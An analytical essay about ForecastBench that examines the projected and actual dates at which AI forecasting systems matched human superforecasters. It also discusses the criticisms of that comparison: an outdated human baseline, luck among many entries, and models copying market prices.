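The fitted line gives a later date because it does not pass through GPT-4.5's score. The line falls by 0.016 a year and reaches parity in November 2026, so it was at about 0.109 in February 2025. GPT-4.5 scored 0.008 better, which put it half a year ahead of the trend, and the division is correct only if that lead lasts. The line is the safer guide because record scores are usually partly luck, and some of GPT-4.5's lead came from copying market prices.

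Bastani and colleagues also projected a parity date for each type of question, and both dates came before the overall one. This is probably because different models led on each type, OpenAI's o3 on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 on market questions. Each separate projection follows the best score on that type, but the overall score is an average of the two, so a single model has to do well on both to reach parity overall.

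The institute updated the projection twice in the next five months, first in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) and then in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds). The table gives the projected parity dates, with 95% intervals for the overall date.

| Published | Overall | Dataset questions | Market questions |
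|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | November 2026 (December 2025 to January 2028) | June 2026 | March 2026 |
| January 2026 | November 2026 (January 2026 to November 2027) | June 2026 | August 2026 |
| March 2026, Brier score | March 2027 (February 2026 to January 2028) | not given | not given |
| March 2026, Brier Index | May 2027 (April 2026 to May 2028) | not given | not given |

The projected date for overall parity moved four months later between January and March, although the top two AI systems were the same both times and trailed the superforecasters by the same 0.017. The fitted line must therefore have changed, probably because earlier models' scores shifted as more of their questions resolved.

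The last two rows score the same forecasts on different scales. The Brier Index is (1 − √Brier score) × 100, so always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. An improvement of 0.01 in the Brier score adds about 1.6 index points when the score is near 0.10, and about 1.8 points when it is near 0.08. Steady progress on the Brier score therefore speeds up on the index. A straight line fitted to the index misses this speedup and reaches parity two months later. Kučinskas and colleagues had no strong evidence about which scale showed more linear progress. They also warned that the intervals cover uncertainty in fitting the line, but not the chance that progress stops being linear.

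People asked for their own judgment gave later dates. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster in a survey the institute published in February 2026 expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2033.

### What happened by July 2026

AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, a month before the date the institute had projected twice. On market questions, a system from the company Cassi AI first ranked above them on June 29, according to Dominus.

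The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether each leading system was less accurate than the superforecasters on the overall score. Cassi's system was about a quarter of a standard error behind, with a p-value of 0.41, meaning that a system as accurate as the superforecasters would fall at least that far behind 41% of the time. Two systems from xAI (p-values of 0.16 and 0.15) and one from Google DeepMind (0.14) were each about one standard error behind.

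The announcement came four months before the date in the first two projections, and eight to ten months before the dates in the third. July 2026 lies inside all four intervals. Cowen's guess was also about right, and Silver's was far too late.

However, the institute's July test was easier to meet than parity on the fitted line. The line reaches parity when the two scores are equal, but a system that is still behind can count as statistically indistinguishable if the data are too noisy to confirm the gap. The best system still scored slightly worse in July, so the November date may have been more accurate than it looks.

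A team had already reported passing the easier test in November 2025. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system whose results on ForecastBench were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters' results. Its Brier score was 0.108 and theirs was 0.111, according to Metaculus's summary, *AI Forecasting in 2026*. But this was a backtest, in which the system forecasts events that have already happened while its developers try to keep the outcomes out of its search results. Information about the outcomes still leaked into about 1.65% of the search results. Metaculus judged that no claim of parity up to then had been tested strictly enough to rule out leakage or noise.

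### A human baseline from 2024

Eight days after the July announcement, Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the comparison measured AI systems that keep improving against "a frozen human baseline". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer. But the institute itself lists the age of the baseline as its first caveat, and adds that the statistical extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

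The conditions of the 2024 round probably made the superforecasters less accurate than they can be. They answered many questions under heavy time pressure, worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* puts the average at around eight forecasters per question, compared with 16 or more on a basic client project, where they can confer and revise. Good Judgment also points out that developers now know what kinds of dataset questions to expect and where the answers come from, while the superforecasters had no such preparation.

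A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's October post made the opposite complaint, that it was unfair to compare one model's forecast with the median of a group of superforecasters. The criticism was reasonable for the October comparison, because a median cancels out many individual errors, but it doesn't apply to the leading systems of 2026, which also combine several forecasts.

Good Judgment cited the Metaculus contests, where the professionals had always won "by a large margin", as an example of a human benchmark that stays up to date. Metaculus had not yet published the results of its two 2026 rounds, in which, Wilson reports, the bots and the professionals finished almost level. The professionals in those rounds worked as a team and answered the same questions as the bots in the same few days, so the near tie is the best evidence that the old baseline was not the only reason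 for the July result.

The superforecasters' published Brier Index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. The institute subtracts each question's difficulty from the score, then adds back the average difficulty of all the questions. Dominus found that this average had risen by 37% in four months. The change applies to every entrant, so it doesn't affect who leads on market questions. But anyone fitting a line to the leaderboard's human scores would conclude that superforecasters were getting worse.

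Converting the April and August scores back into margins over the market price shows that AI systems took the lead on market questions by improving, not because of the shift in the scale. In April, the superforecasters were 0.017 better than the price, and the best AI system was about 0.002 worse. By August, Cassi's newer system was 0.022 better than the price.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, whose scores would replace those from 2024. No results had appeared by early December. Good Judgment has warned that a round run like the last one would repeat its flaws.

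### Hundreds of entries

As in the Metaculus Cup, a large field makes it more likely that the leader got there by luck. A superforecaster in the February survey wrote of ForecastBench that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

The effect can be large. Suppose ten systems are all one standard error less accurate than the superforecasters and their luck is independent. On average, the best-scoring of the ten will seem to be about half a standard error ahead. In practice the entries answer many of the same questions, so their luck is partly shared and the effect is smaller.

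In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the institute's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. By mid-April, after more questions had resolved, three of them had dropped back. Luck may explain the brief lead, which Good Judgment called noise. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard. The institute expects most early rankings to hold, but many of the 17 were close to the human score.

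Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was significantly better once the analysis allowed for the number of tests. Without that allowance, two of the strongest results stand out:

| Forecaster | Margin over the market price | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system of May 2026 | 0.0220 | 0.0055 to 0.0403 |
| Superforecaster median | 0.0173 | 0.0016 to 0.0354 |

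Dominus argues that these two don't need the allowance because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its standard in 2024. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute named because it topped the same leaderboard, on largely the same questions. Luck could have helped put it there. The difference between the two margins is also much smaller than the uncertainty in either, so the data don't show which forecaster was better.

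### Copying the market price

The institute included the market's price in the prompt for market questions, and several models repeated it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It gave exactly the market's figure on 26 of 122 questions, and its typical forecast was half a percentage point away. Bastani and colleagues reported this themselves. They said that copying the price worked because prediction markets are highly accurate, but that it revealed little about the models' own ability.

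The early scoring method also rewarded copying the crowd. According to a presentation by the benchmark's team (ForecastBench, 2025), they scored forecasts on a market question against the crowd's current forecast until the question resolved. A model that repeated a recent price would have earned a nearly perfect score on any open question.

Copying the market price also distorted the trend. On market questions, models given the price improved by 0.015 a year, compared with 0.036 for models without it. A model that repeats the price does about as well as the market from the start and has little room to improve, so the slower trend was a poor measure of how fast the models' own forecasting was improving.

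Dominus calculated the score a forecaster would get on market questions if it repeated the price in the prompt, and compared that score with the actual results of August 2026.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| The institute's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The institute's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
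| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The plain models would have done better if they had always repeated the market price. The superforecasters had also seen this price, and one of them wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right".

Good Judgment complained that the July announcement did not mention copying, and said that nobody had explored whether the top systems were forecasting independently. Four weeks later, Dominus published figures that partly address this. The market price in the prompt was ten days old, so a system could improve on it by looking up the latest price, but that would raise its index only to 72.3, more than four points below Cassi's score. Cassi's system therefore did more than copy. It does compare its forecast with the market price, however, and has a language model review the forecast when the two differ significantly. Bastani and colleagues report that this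 step improved its Brier score by almost 0.01, more than half the gap between the best systems and the superforecasters at the time. On market questions, Cassi matched the superforecasters at improving on a price, which is a narrower skill than forecasting without one.

Most earlier systems had not clearly improved on the market price. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) backtested five of the institute's strongest entrants and a new system on 400 questions from two rounds in autumn 2025. On market questions, none of the four outside methods with published comparisons, including an earlier Cassi system, was significantly better than the price alone, but Murphy's own system beat it by 3.7 index points. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) studied 25 rounds and found that plain models added almost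 no information beyond the price, while superforecasters added at least ten times as much. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on the US central bank's interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did no better than the market. The system's explanation for one forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". In September 2025 the superforecasters were 100% sure of a rate cut, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s. The cut happened, but a 92% forecast of it has a squared error of only 0.0064. The bank meets about eight times a year, so the test had too few decisions to show a reliable difference.

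### Specialised systems and plain models

The October 2025 line followed models that had a standard prompt and no access to news. The systems that reached parity in July could use any tools their developers chose. In xAI's entry, a model with web search and a programming tool made eight forecasts and averaged them. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information, gets forecasts from several models and has another model combine them.

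The projection therefore applied to one kind of entrant, and a different kind reached parity with superforecasters first. Bastani and colleagues had warned that more sophisticated systems would probably do better than the models they had tested.

It is harder to say whether the projected date was right for plain models. Scott Alexander estimated on Astral Codex Ten that they are about six months behind the specialised systems. If so, they would reach parity around January 2027, six months after the July announcement and two months after the projected date. This is a rough check, because his estimate covers forecasting in general and he gives no figures for ForecastBench. It suggests that the trend line was a little too optimistic about plain models, the entrants it was fitted to, although the July announcement had made it look too cautious.

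### Whether forecasting has a ceiling

Reaching parity doesn't settle whether AI will go on to forecast much better than people. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan predict that AI won't do much better, at least on geopolitical events, than teams of people using simple automated tools. Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence* summarises their reason as "irreducible error", the part of the error that no forecaster can remove.

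The Brier score shows what this means. If an event has a true probability p, given everything anyone could know at the time, a forecast of f has an expected score of

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the forecaster's own error, which is zero when f equals p. For an event with a 60% chance, the irreducible error is 0.24, so even a perfect forecaster would do only slightly better than someone who always says 50%.

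In March 2026 the superforecasters' score was 0.086, and nobody knows how much of it is irreducible. If 0.07 is, AI systems improving by 0.016 a year would reach that limit one year after parity. If 0.04 is, they would reach it after almost three years. A limit below the superforecasters' score would not have delayed parity, so the accuracy of the projected date is not evidence against one.

In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, published in AGI Friday, Daniel Reeves says he expects AI to become at most slightly superhuman at forecasting. He thinks that most predictions are about as hard as predicting next month's weather and that a very simple statistical model does nearly as well as anything else. His evidence includes a study he co-wrote in 2010, in which prediction markets beat simple models by only 3% for sports results and 6% for film revenues.

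Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, putting the chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans at about 70%. He argues that sport is a special case because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams equal and results uncertain. In Reeves's sports data, prediction markets scored about 0.04 better than a forecaster who always says 50%. The Metaculus professionals beat that baseline by 0.13, mostly on geopolitical questions, so those questions are much more predictable than sport.

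Alexander also tried to estimate the limit, on a scale where the average person scores 0, professional superforecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. If AI improves on the best humans by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models, it would stop at 56. If it improves on Samotsvety, a leading team of forecasters, by as much as that team says it improved on ordinary superforecasters, it would stop at 65. Both figures assume that the next improvement will be as large as an earlier one, which is the point in dispute, and Alexander doesn't claim they are convincing.

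de Neufville, who a year earlier had thought AI was not close to human performance, argues from the systems' mistakes. Some still can't read web pages that people can, and developers should be able to fix this, so he doubts that they are near their limit. Fixing such faults would lower a system's own error, but it wouldn't show how much error is irreducible.

Murphy tried to find an upper bound by letting his system search pages published after the forecast date, which raised its index on market questions by 14 points. Much of that gain comes from reading about the outcome, so no real forecaster could achieve all of it.

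Measuring the gap again a year or two after parity would be a better test. If the trend continues, AI should lead a fixed human baseline by about 0.016 after one year and 0.032 after two. If people are already close to the limit, the lead should stay near zero even as models improve at other tasks.

The number of questions needed to confirm a lead depends on how much the scores vary. The interval for the superforecasters in Dominus's analysis implies that the difference between their score and the market's has a standard deviation of about 0.065 per question. If the difference between AI and human forecasts varies as much, 130 resolved questions would give an 80% chance of confirming a lead of 0.016. Confirming a lead of 0.005, closer to what Reeves expects, would take about 1,300. Two years after the 2024 round, only 57 of its market questions had resolved.

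A test of Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction would need teams of humans, using ordinary tools, to answer the same geopolitical questions as the AI at the same time. The organisers would also have to name the AI systems in advance, so that they could not later pick one that had done well by luck. If those systems led by 0.03 two years after parity, the prediction would be wrong. If they were still level with the humans, the prediction might be right, or the questions might be too easy to show a difference between good forecasters. On about half of ForecastBench's market questions, the price is within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. A contest meant to find a ceiling on forecasting accuracy would have to leave out most of those.
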